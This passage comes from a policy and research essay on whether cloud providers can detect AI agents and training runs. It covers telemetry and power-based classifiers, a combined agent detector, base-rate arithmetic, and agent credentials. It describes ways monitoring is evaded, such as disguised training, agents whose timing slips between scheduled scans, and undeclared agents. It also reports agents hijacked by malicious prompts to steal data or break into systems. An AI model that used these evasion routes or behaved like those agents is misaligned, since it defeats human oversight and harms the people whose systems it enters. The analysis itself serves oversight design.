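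Two hosting providers may also be involved. According to the carbon study, GitHub's machines for Actions run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a customer requests GitHub's own agent, GitHub has a record of the request and doesn't need to detect the agent, but to Azure it looks like another short-lived machine belonging to GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub and could ask for the record, but a smaller CI company that rents its machines from a competitor has no reason to share its customer records.

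Reading the workflow file would help the CI company find agents that customers add themselves, but not reliably. The Java tool's workflow, for example, runs a script called `install_examples.sh`. Despite its name, that script could start an agent without any change to the workflow file, so the company would also have to read the script and whatever it downloads.

### Recognising AI training

Cloud providers may find large AI training runs easier to recognise than agents. Proposals to regulate the most powerful AI models often depend on providers noticing when a customer trains one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers could likely recognise these runs from data that many already collect, such as the number of chips rented, power use and traffic between machines. It cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy.

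The 95% figure is based on data from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,430 jobs on an MIT computer cluster. All the jobs were neural networks, and the classifier had to identify which network each one was. It was not tested on distinguishing AI from other workloads, such as weather simulations, or agents from automated jobs, such as backups. Even so, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training and rates the method as ready to use where customers cooperate.

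Heim and colleagues were more cautious. They pointed out that the researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses nine readings that GPUs report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, including 421 runs of disguised training, and tested the classifier on disguises that weren't in its training data.

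A dishonest operator might falsify readings from its own hardware, so others have studied measuring electricity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre and looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second.

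*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a classifier that was trained only on permitted work running on one GPU and flagged everything else.

| Study | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
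| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second samples of training flagged | Included in the main result |

These results are good, but two of the studies used a single GPU and one used only simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues add that any load with a similar rhythm would trigger their detector, possibly including large batches of ordinary model use. They also used a very small model and didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. Still, the evidence suggests that hiding a training run is difficult and usually slows it substantially. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%.

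### Why this doesn't carry over to agents

Training is detectable because it requires certain work on the customer's rented chips. Rahman and Tajdari explain that training involves calculating how to adjust the model as well as producing an output, which together take about three times as much computation as producing the output alone. A customer can spread this work out but can't train the model without it.

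An agent that uses a model hosted by an outside provider does hardly any distinctive work on its rented server. Choosing each command is what makes it an agent, and that happens on the provider's machines. The rented server may not have a GPU, in which case none of the nine readings is available.

Training AI models at the scale that worries regulators is rare and takes many specialised chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers start with customers who rent enough of these chips to train a leading model, which lets providers ignore almost everyone else. An agent, however, can run on the cheapest server a provider offers, so a provider looking for agents would have to examine nearly all its customers, including those who pay a few euros a month.

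If the customer runs the model on a rented GPU, as in the GLM runs, the training classifiers become somewhat more useful because they can distinguish training from inference (using a finished model). But this doesn't separate agents with a local model from the document-sorting job (4) or the support chatbot (5), since all of them run inference.

Kimpson's approach of learning the permitted work first may not suit CI, where a provider would record a customer's normal pipeline and then flag any run that looked different. The permitted work in Kimpson's experiment was one small model answering requests or sitting idle, which looks much the same every day. A CI pipeline tests code that has just changed, so its resource use changes too. Even in the experiment, when Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

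Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether a cloud provider could spot dangerous uses of AI from unusual amounts of computing. They doubt that such uses would stand out, even for tasks that need a lot of computation, such as searching large amounts of code for security holes. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud-level monitoring is feasible. An agent that averages 13% of one core would be much harder to notice, even if its owner did nothing to disguise it. If the same server also hosted a moderately busy website, the website's visitors would account for most of the activity.

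## Combining signals, and what errors cost at cloud scale

A call to a language model may come from an agent, a chatbot or a sorting job, and a burst of memory use may come from an agent or from any test suite. A provider might identify agents more reliably by combining the two kinds of evidence. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector must combine them, and they tested one combination on a laptop.

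### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a running program p, its footprint, into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The identity, ι(p), consists of strings that name a particular product or service, such as a publisher's name or the host name of a remote service. The behaviour, β(p), is everything else: which processes start which others, what they do to files, and the number, duration, timing and volume of network connections. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour, because thousands of different programs run under them.

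Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Suppose a is an agent that keeps a connection open to Anthropic's model service and sends commands to a shell, and b is an ordinary script that does the same things at the same times but connects to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead. A detector that reads only behaviour gives the same result for both, so it must either flag the script or miss the agent.

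Canale and Soulis admit that this is logically trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins. Many do on a developer's computer, where package installers, test runners and administrators' scripts all hold encrypted connections and start shells. In the cloud, the plain CI pipeline (2) and the coding agent in CI (6) are near-twins.

Near-twins still differ slightly, and Canale and Soulis concede that a better behavioural detector might use the differences. Examples are the packet pattern of a streamed reply and an agent's tendency to run its next command just after the reply ends. Both count as behaviour under their definition, so their argument doesn't rule out a detector based on timing. Such a detector would still fail on ordinary programs with the same timing, but nobody has measured how common those programs are.

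### The combined rule and its test

As a remedy, Canale and Soulis propose flagging a process as a probable agent if it communicates with a language model and has also started a command shell or an interpreter (a program that runs scripts), either directly or through a process it started. The first condition concerns identity and the second behaviour. The rule is narrower than their definition of an agent, since an agent that edits files or fetches web pages within its own process may never start a shell.

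They built the rule into Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, and tested it on one workstation against three simpler detectors. The test had 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents, and 9 ordinary workloads. The agents were short scripts that contacted real services with an invalid key, so they received no model output, and most of them sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. Three of the ordinary workloads exactly matched agents in the test, five were common developer tasks such as `npm install`, and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI software.

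Canale and Soulis ran everything five times. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the runs made with an ordinary user's permissions.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product file names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% |
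| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Among the workstation's own software, the broader detector also flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows desktop program, Explorer. The list of product names matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

Agent Detector's perfect score relies partly on weaker evidence, such as a bare connection to an address range that a model provider uses only for its models. The combined rule by itself flagged 10 of the 12 agents, missing one that drove a browser instead of a shell and one that worked intermittently. It flagged none of the three AI components, which is encouraging because one of them called a model repeatedly without having any tools. But Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results from the same test, so some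 of the cases only confirm that the corrections work.

The test also scanned each agent within seconds of its start. Detection is easiest then because name lookups expire after one to five minutes. Agents that opened a new connection for each call were easier to follow for longer. The detector attributed 25 of the 31 connections it could have caught.

In a separate experiment, one agent called the model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. Agent Detector reported it in 15 scans, always because of the connection. The combined rule, which requires the connection and a shell at the same moment, detected it in only 4. Requiring two signals at once reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more agents with intermittent signals.

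### From a laptop to a rented server

Agent Detector runs inside the operating system it examines, while a hosting provider usually stands outside the customer's virtual machine. One test case resembles the provider's position. Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on the Windows computer, and every detector missed it because neither its processes nor its connections were visible from Windows. A provider has one advantage, which is that the virtual machine's traffic has to cross the provider's network.

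GuardDuty, the threat-detection service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, illustrates what remains. It can analyse the traffic records of a customer's servers without installing anything on them. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, it can also read name lookups if the customer uses AWS's own name service, which is the default. These records still support the first half of the combined rule, with the gaps that gateways, relays and local models create.

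AWS cannot observe the half about shells from outside the customer's machine. It says its current virtual servers have no mechanism for any person or system to read their memory, and that this is a deliberate restriction no operator can bypass. To see processes, AWS needs a monitoring program inside the machine.

Google Cloud, by contrast, scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software. It does this from outside the machine, through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones. It scans each machine when it starts and every 30 minutes after that, collecting application names and each process's processor use. Google's description doesn't mention recording which process started which, but the scan also inspects the operating system's internal list of processes, so Google could probably work it out. The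 scans are on by default for customers of a premium security package, who can switch them off. They don't work on machines with encrypted memory or Arm processors.

Managed containers are the easiest case. Google's Cloud Run runs containers for customers who don't want to manage servers. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Run Threat Detection overview*, customers can turn on a watcher process that monitors a container for as long as it runs and raises an alert when a program that doesn't normally start shells starts one. Together with the network records, these alerts would preserve most of the combined rule. A known fault is that if the watcher stops early, it doesn't restart, and nothing indicates that it has stopped.

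Providers offer these services to protect customers from intruders, and a customer who wants to hide an agent can leave the optional ones off. A law could make them compulsory, but AWS would then have to redesign its servers or require a monitoring program on every server.

The next table shows the results of applying both versions of the rule to the eight test workloads, if the provider can recognise every call to a model.

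| Workload | Calls a model | Calls a model and starts a shell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly backup | No | No |
| 2. CI pipeline | No | No |
| 3. Scaling by forecast | No | No |
| 4. Document sorting | Yes | Usually no |
| 5. Support chatbot | Yes | Usually no |
| 6. Coding agent in CI | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Personal agent | Yes | Usually yes |
| 8. Supervised coding agent | If its loop runs on the server | If its loop runs on the server |

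The full rule does fairly well here, but it would wrongly flag a sorting job that starts a shell to convert each PDF into text, and it would miss a chatbot agent that issues refunds through a payment company's website. With either version, the provider still can't tell whether anyone is supervising the coding agent.

A provider that sees only whole servers could use a cruder rule that flags any server that calls a model and runs a shell at some point. This would catch nearly every server that calls a model, because cron normally uses a shell to start its jobs.

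### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if agents are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000,000 workloads and 1% of them, or 10,000, are agents. A detector with a recall of 95% flags 9,500 of the agents. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 ordinary workloads. Its precision is 9,500 / (9,500 + 9,900), or 49%, so slightly more than half of the flagged workloads are ordinary.

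In general, with a share p of agents, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

| Share of agents | False-positive rate | Agents flagged | Ordinary workloads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

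When agents are rare, precision depends mostly on how the false-positive rate compares with the share of agents. If the two are about equal, roughly half the alarms are false. A smaller share would be false if agents became common, as the last row shows. Nobody seems to know the real share of agents in any cloud, and even for office computers, Canale and Soulis leave measuring it to a future study.

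Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how well an intrusion detection system can perform. Axelsson (2000) explains why with a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

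People who know the argument can still be surprised by how many false positives they get. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the low share of real attacks.

Accuracy hides the problem, as it did when Li and colleagues tested classifiers on mostly benign runs. The detector in the first row of the table classifies 98.96% of workloads correctly, slightly fewer than if it had never flagged anything. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) considers accuracy irrelevant for finding attacks for this reason, and complains that researchers often test on data with far too many attacks, 40% in one case.

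The same caution applies to Agent Detector's test, in which agents made up 12 of the 21 programs that count towards precision. The narrower behavioural detector had 69% precision, 75% recall and a 44% false-positive rate. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of programs were agents, its precision would be below 2%. That estimate is probably too low, since three of the detector's four false alarms came from twins that Canale and Soulis built to defeat it.

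Agent Detector flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about a third, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 ordinary workloads, randomly sampled from those the provider hosts, with no false alarms.

The arithmetic is also why combining signals can help so much. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30,000 of the million workloads call a model and that these include all 10,000 agents. Looking only at this group raises the share of agents from 1% to 33%, so even a quite poor second signal can be useful. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%, it would flag 9,500 agents and 4,000 other programs, for a precision of 70%. Applied to all million workloads, the same signal would raise about 198,000 false alarms. This only works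 if the provider can see the calls, so the first step would miss agents behind private relays.

### Why repeated scans help less than they seem to

A provider could make up for low recall by scanning more often. If each scan finds an agent with probability r, and the scans are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in k scans is 1 − (1 − r)^k. The same formula applies to false alarms, so scanning more often also increases the chance of flagging an ordinary workload by mistake.

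The table continues the illustration with 10,000 agents among 1,000,000 workloads. It assumes that every agent is as intermittent as the one Agent Detector reported in 15 of 40 scans, and that each scan has a 0.1% false-positive rate. The provider scans once an hour and flags a workload after a single positive result.

| Scans | Agents flagged | Ordinary workloads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
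| 1 | 3,750 | 990 | 79% |
| 5 | About 9,050 | About 4,940 | 65% |
| 24 (one day) | Nearly all | About 23,500 | 30% |
| 168 (one week) | Nearly all | About 153,000 | 6% |

The provider could reduce false alarms by waiting for several positive results. If it flagged only workloads with at least three positives in a day, the same assumptions would give a recall of 99.9% and about two false alarms among 990,000 ordinary workloads. These figures are unrealistically good because they assume that the results are independent.

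When an ordinary workload triggers a detector, the cause is usually still there an hour later. VS Code holds encrypted connections and starts shells all day, so a behavioural rule that flags it once will probably flag it again. If false alarms always came from the same 990 workloads, repeated scans would add none, but requiring three positives wouldn't remove any either. In practice, some false alarms probably persist and others don't. One advantage of the persistent ones is that an analyst can clear a workload once and tell the detector to ignore it.

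Scans of agents aren't independent either. In the main test, Canale and Soulis found the intermittent agent in three of the five runs with an ordinary user's permissions and in none of the five with an administrator's. Timing caused this difference, not the permissions. Both the scans and the agent's calls followed regular schedules, and the detector succeeded only when its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, just before the agent closed its connection.

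Something similar could happen to the personal agent (7). Suppose it wakes every 30 minutes and works for one minute, and a provider scans memory every 30 minutes, as Google does. If the scans came at random times, the provider would have about an 80% chance of catching the agent at work at least once in a day's 48 scans. If both schedules were perfectly regular, each scan would fall at the same point in the agent's cycle. The provider would then have a 29 in 30 chance of never catching the agent, and would otherwise catch it every time. Scanning at random times would fix this. Continuous records, such as traffic logs, avoid the problem, but they can't show what happened inside the machine.

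### What a false alarm costs

Whether 49% precision is acceptable depends on what the provider does with a flagged workload. In the first illustration, there is about one false alarm for every real agent flagged, so a response is worthwhile if its average benefit when the flag is correct exceeds its average harm when the flag is wrong. If 0.1% of workloads are agents, there are more than ten false alarms for every real agent flagged, so the average benefit must be more than ten times the average harm.

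**A log entry** is the least burdensome response. If nobody acts on it, a false alarm uses a little storage and leaves an incorrect record about a customer. The burden becomes large once someone has to check it. Erbacher uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that rate, checking the 19,400 alarms in the first illustration would take about 1,600 hours, which is most of a working year for one person, and just over half of that time would be spent on ordinary workloads. CI would keep producing new alarms, often about machines that no longer existed when the analyst got to them.

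AI could do much of the checking. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect cyberattacks by AI agents, recommend using AI to filter and prioritise alerts. This would reduce the cost per alarm, perhaps by a lot. However, neither a model nor a person can tell from traffic records alone whether a process started a shell.

Accepting many false alarms may be sensible when the target is an attack. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends this, with analysts sorting through the alarms, because a missed attack can do great damage. Missing a harmless coding agent matters much less, so the case for accepting many false alarms is weaker under a duty that covers all unattended agents.

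**Asking the customer** leaves the provider with less to check, since the customer normally knows whether the program is an agent. The customer can also say whether anyone is supervising it, which no detector can determine. If each answer takes ten minutes, customers would spend 1,650 hours responding to the 9,900 false alarms. The provider could reduce this by sending one question per customer rather than per workload, because a company with 400 similar CI jobs needs to explain them only once.

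The bigger risk is that customers start ignoring alerts. Agent Detector responds with a notice that the user has to acknowledge, and Canale and Soulis expect that a detector that interrupted every build would lose its users' trust within a day. A customer who is hiding an agent can also deny it.

**A shutdown** does far more harm. In May 2019 the hosting provider DigitalOcean locked the account of Raisup, a two-person startup, because of an ordinary batch job. The Register's *'We lost everything, our servers, and one year of database backups'* (2019) reports that the job was a Python script the company ran from time to time to make its data easier to process.

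DigitalOcean's detector for cryptocurrency mining combined several signals. The company's *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident* lists processor load, the way the customer created servers, and payment history. The customer, Raisup, had started ten servers at once, run them at nearly full load, and paid with credit, so it had no payment history. All three signals suggested mining, but Raisup was not mining.

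The customer replied within 13 minutes of the lock, but DigitalOcean took 12 hours to restore the account. The employee who restored it forgot to mark the heavy processor use as approved. About three hours later, the same detector locked the account again when the script next ran. Another employee reviewed the case 29 hours after the customer's next reply and refused access permanently. DigitalOcean reversed this the same day, after the founder complained on Twitter. It then considered requiring two employees to agree before a final refusal, and having a person review accounts more than 90 days old instead of switching them off automatically.

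Mistakes like this still happen, and they can affect far more people. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a platform where other companies run their software. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) puts the number of users at 3 million. Railway regained access to its account ten minutes after finding the cause, but the outage lasted about eight hours because, as Khanduri and De Arkland explain in *Incident Report* (2026), the disks, servers and network each had to recover separately. Railway also kept its traffic-routing information on Google's machines, so customers' programs on Amazon's cloud and Railway's own hardware became unreachable while still running.

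Neither company was looking for AI agents, but automatically shutting down suspected agents would carry the same risk. In the illustration, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would shut down 990 ordinary workloads, any of which could be supporting another company's customers.

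## Declared agents: registration, credentials and dedicated services

A hosting provider could avoid much of this guesswork by having customers declare their agents in advance. A customer can do this by giving the agent a credential, listing it in an inventory, or renting a service designed for running agents.

### How an agent presents a credential

An agent identity credential is a piece of digitally signed data, called a token, that identifies an agent and whoever answers for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, whose May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes such credentials for hospitals, banks and other critical services, describe three necessary parts: a lasting identifier for each agent, a description of the agent, and a registry that records which identifiers are valid. Their worked example uses OIDC-A, a proposed extension of a common login protocol. An invented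 hospital has an agent that submits claims to an insurer:

1. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, a service that issues credentials. The identity provider signs a token containing the identifier Agent85CTQ, the hospital's name, the agent's model, the one task it may do (submitting claims) and the employee who gave it that authority.
2. The agent contacts the insurer's system and presents the token.
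3. The insurer's server checks the signature, which would no longer match if somebody had altered the token, and confirms with the registry that the identifier is still active.
4. The server compares the agent's requests with its permitted task. When the agent also starts asking for the patient's past insurance records, the insurer blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations about Agent85CTQ and contacts the hospital. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

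The hospital's hosting provider learns nothing from this exchange, because the token travels inside an encrypted connection between the hospital's server and the insurer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that the detection benefits go mainly to an agent's potential targets. A hosting provider would see the token only if the agent presented it to the provider, for instance when renting another machine, or if the provider also ran the identity service.

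Microsoft rents out servers and also sells an identity service, Entra. Entra can issue an agent's credentials, watch for failed access attempts or sudden spikes in sign-ins, and let an administrator mark the agent as compromised. This works well within one company's systems, but only for agents that the company has registered.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has a simpler scheme called signed agents. Lee explained in *The age of agents* (August 2025) that the platform running an agent's browser signs each web request, and Cloudflare checks the signature. Agent makers apply through a form, and a public directory lists accepted agents and their traffic. To qualify, an agent must generally take its instructions from an end user instead of a single company, its platform must sign its requests, and it must follow Cloudflare's policy.

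None of these conditions mentions a language model. Cloudflare put its own remote-browser service in the category, and customers can also use it for ordinary automation. A script that takes a nightly screenshot of a web page would presumably carry the same signature as an agent booking a flight. But the coding agent in CI (6) might not qualify, because it works for a company. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that the signature identifies the operator, not the individual agent.

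### What ordinary credentials lack

Ordinary workloads have credentials too. The nightly backup (1) logs in with a service account, which usually works on only one platform. Many programs use session tokens, which expire after a single interaction. By contrast, an agent's identifier is supposed to stay the same over time and across every service the agent uses.

The underlying technology is mostly old. Companies already use a framework called SPIFFE to issue short-lived credentials to programs, and they could use it for agents too. The cryptography would be the same for the backup and the personal agent (7). Only the description attached to the credential would identify the agent, and someone at the customer's company has to write that description.

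Other organisations can check only part of what an agent declares. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, current schemes are better at verifying who issued a credential and who operates the agent than at verifying the agent's permissions or who is accountable for it. The schemes don't cover the code around the model or the tools it uses. Cloud providers could confirm some of this in controlled settings, but few do yet. An agent's behaviour also keeps changing as it calls tools and starts other agents.

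A valid credential therefore proves that the hospital called its program an agent. That is probably enough for a register, because nobody has much reason to register a backup job as an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider a missing credential a useful warning sign, and it would be one at an insurer that requires credentials from all agents. But it means little in a data centre, where backup jobs don't have credentials either.

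### NIST's unfinished standards

The US standards agency NIST has been working on agent identity since early 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including SPIFFE, could apply to agents. One aim is to help access systems distinguish agents from humans. A duty on hosting providers would require distinguishing agents from other software, but the proposal mostly treats "software and AI agents" together. It includes a question for the public about how AI agents differ from other software agents.

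The project would start with agents inside companies, including those in automated deployment pipelines, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. This is a sensible place to start, but a hosting provider's customers are external, and the provider has little reason to trust some of them.

NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a talk on 10 November and still described the demonstration project as "planned". Meanwhile, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting login tokens in September (NIST, 2026), and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles in October for systems that manage agents' identities.

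One open question is how long an agent's identity should last. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and recommended short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want identifiers that persist so that investigators can follow an agent from one incident to the next. Both aims can be met by putting a lasting identifier in a series of short-lived tokens. But someone has to decide what counts as the same agent. If the coding agent in CI gets a new identifier for each eight-minute run, a busy company will soon have thousands of identifiers for agents that no longer exist. If the pipeline keeps one identifier, the company has a single useful entry, but it must record separately which runs used the agent.

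### Inventories

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", as quoted by Sabin, and for logs that nobody can secretly alter. According to Josh Gottheimer's office, organisations would learn how to verify who built and operates each agent using more than "just a vendor's word", and how to revoke an agent's access at any time.

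The bill's sponsors are right not to settle for self-attestation, in which a vendor vouches for its own product. A signed credential can confirm which company issued the agent, but the organisation still depends on that company's description of what the agent does, unless it monitors the agent itself. The bill also asks for monitoring.

An organisation is better placed than its hosting provider to compile the list of its agents, because it can read its own source code, check its software contracts and ask its staff. Even so, Gottheimer's office says that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents they have. The office gives no figures and is promoting a bill, but the claim is plausible because an employee can install an agent in minutes and software suppliers add agents to existing products. A customer's honest declaration to its hosting provider could therefore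 omit many of its agents.

The inventory would also stay with the customer. A provider would benefit only if customers had to pass on the relevant entries, perhaps by labeling each rented machine that runs an agent. Cloud customers often label machines already, to divide the bill between departments, so this would take little extra work, but they could easily forget to do it.

### Services sold for running agents

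The provider needs no label if the customer has bought a product designed for agents. Cloudways (2026), part of DigitalOcean, sells managed servers that come with one of two open-source agent programs, OpenClaw or Hermes. If the personal agent ran on one of these servers, Cloudways would know about it from the order.

Cloudways' terms of service, last updated on 13 October 2026, show that a host may know little else. The customer supplies the access key for another company's language model and pays that company directly. Cloudways says the traffic between agent and model is outside its "visibility and control", and it doesn't monitor what flows through the agent. It can't tell from the order whether the customer has connected a model, so some of the "agents" in its records may be idle software.

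The terms leave nearly everything else to the customer:

- The customer decides what the agent may access and is solely responsible for what it does, including any abilities that it develops by itself.
- The customer must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions.
- The customer must check that the agent's use is lawful. Cloudways does not assess or approve uses.
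- The customer must secure passwords and keys, and report security incidents.

Cloudways updates the agent software and the servers it runs on. It also supplies templates with instructions that may limit an agent's behaviour, but warns that these limits are only guidance, which the agent may ignore. Cloudways can suspend a server without notice if the server poses an active security risk to the platform, and can disable any agent feature if it reasonably suspects misuse.

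Cloudways's oversight clause is the most interesting one for a duty on unattended agents. It puts the customer in breach if nobody pays appropriate attention to a risky agent, but it doesn't say how often anyone must look, and Cloudways doesn't undertake to check. The provider knows that it hosts an agent and has a promise that somebody is supervising it, but it would not learn from this that the owner had gone on holiday for two weeks and left the agent unattended.

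Customers can also easily avoid a boundary based on products. OpenClaw and Hermes are free to download, so a customer can install either on an ordinary rented server, where these terms don't apply. Some would do this because it was cheaper. If a law imposed extra obligations only on agent products, more customers would do it, and providers might be tempted to rename the products.

### How many agents declare themselves

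No one seems to have published the share of agents that carry a credential, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that most operate without a lasting, verifiable one. They describe dozens of incompatible schemes with no clear favourite. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing". Cloudflare's scheme started in August 2025 with four participants: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. This launch list doesn't show how many take part now.

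NIST says people commonly share their own passwords with agents or give them keys that rarely expire. With these credentials, a provider's logs attribute the agent's actions to a person, which is worse than having no declaration.

Adoption also requires agent makers to issue credentials and services to read them, and each group has little reason to start before the other does. Mittelsteadt and colleagues doubt that critical services will adopt credentials quickly enough without rules or subsidies.

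Elsewhere, agents that declare themselves get access in return. A website can let Cloudflare's signed agents in while blocking unknown bots. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would combine a federal registry of trusted agents with guaranteed access to certain large platforms, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). A hosting provider has less to offer, since its customers can already run whatever they like on the servers they rent. It could offer a discount or promise that declared agents won't trigger automatic shutdowns. Customers might value the promise more after the suspensions of Raisup and Railway. Without some such incentive, customers would declare their agents only because a contract or law required it, and I know of no study that measures how many comply with such a requirement.

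### Customers who stay silent

The main objection to all three forms of declaration is that the customers who declare their agents are the ones who least need watching. A criminal won't register an agent that breaks into hospitals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that agents running on attackers' own models will usually carry no credentials, and that sophisticated attackers will change identities often. Others may forge or steal tokens.

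The objection is right about criminals, but honest customers' agents also cause harm. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers used malicious prompts to make their victims' own agents help steal passwords and keys. OpenAI, whose test agents broke into Hugging Face, would presumably have declared them if its contracts had required it. A declaration wouldn't have stopped the agents, but it could have given investigators someone to contact once they had traced the traffic to the right servers. The owner of the open application on Modal, however, would have had no agent to declare.

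A record like this is the best argument for declaration because it can list who operates the agent, what it is supposed to do and whom to contact at night. In the hospital example, the insurer could contact the right organisation because the token included its name. Hosting providers already know who pays for each server, but in a large company the person who pays may never have heard of the agent.

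If a contract requires customers to declare their agents, failing to declare one is a breach. A provider that found an undeclared agent while investigating a complaint could then act without first proving that the agent had done harm. Most companies would probably comply for this reason alone, as they do with other routine clauses. But many won't know about all their agents, so suspending a customer for a first omission would be harsh.

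Supporters can also argue that declarations shrink the pool a provider has to search. They do, but this helps less than one might expect. Take the earlier illustration of 1,000,000 workloads, 10,000 of them agents, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose the customers declare 9,000 of the agents, and the provider scans everything else:

| | Nobody declares | 90% of agents declared |
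|---|---|---|
| Agents left to find | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Agents flagged | 9,500 | 950 |
| Ordinary workloads flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 49% | 9% |

Declaring agents removes the easy true positives from the provider's alarms, while backups and build jobs still trigger as many false ones as before. The provider therefore has fewer alarms to check, but a much larger share of them are false.

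To fix this, the provider could have customers state whether or not each workload that calls a language model is an agent. In the same illustration, 30,000 workloads call a model. If customers answered truthfully for 90% of both the agents and the other workloads, and didn't answer for the rest, the provider would have only 3,000 left to examine. Of these, the cruder detector from that illustration, with 95% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, would flag 950 agents and 400 other workloads, for a precision of 70%.

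A dishonest customer would answer "not an agent" instead of leaving the question blank, so the provider would have to check a random sample of those answers. But a false answer is easier to punish than a blank one, because the customer can't claim to have overlooked the question.

### Tracing an agent through the model provider's logs

If an undeclared agent causes trouble, the model provider may be able to identify its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. It points out that the traffic in the July attack gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. The model provider's logs link each session to an account, but the provider doesn't know which session to look for.

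The method works by putting something recognisable in front of the agent:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider.
2. That body places a marker in something the agent will read. In a reply to an agent that sends messages, it might be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.
3. It notes when the agent read the marker, and asks model providers to search their logs for a short period around that time.
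4. Each model provider searches its own logs and produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account holder, or pass the result to investigators.

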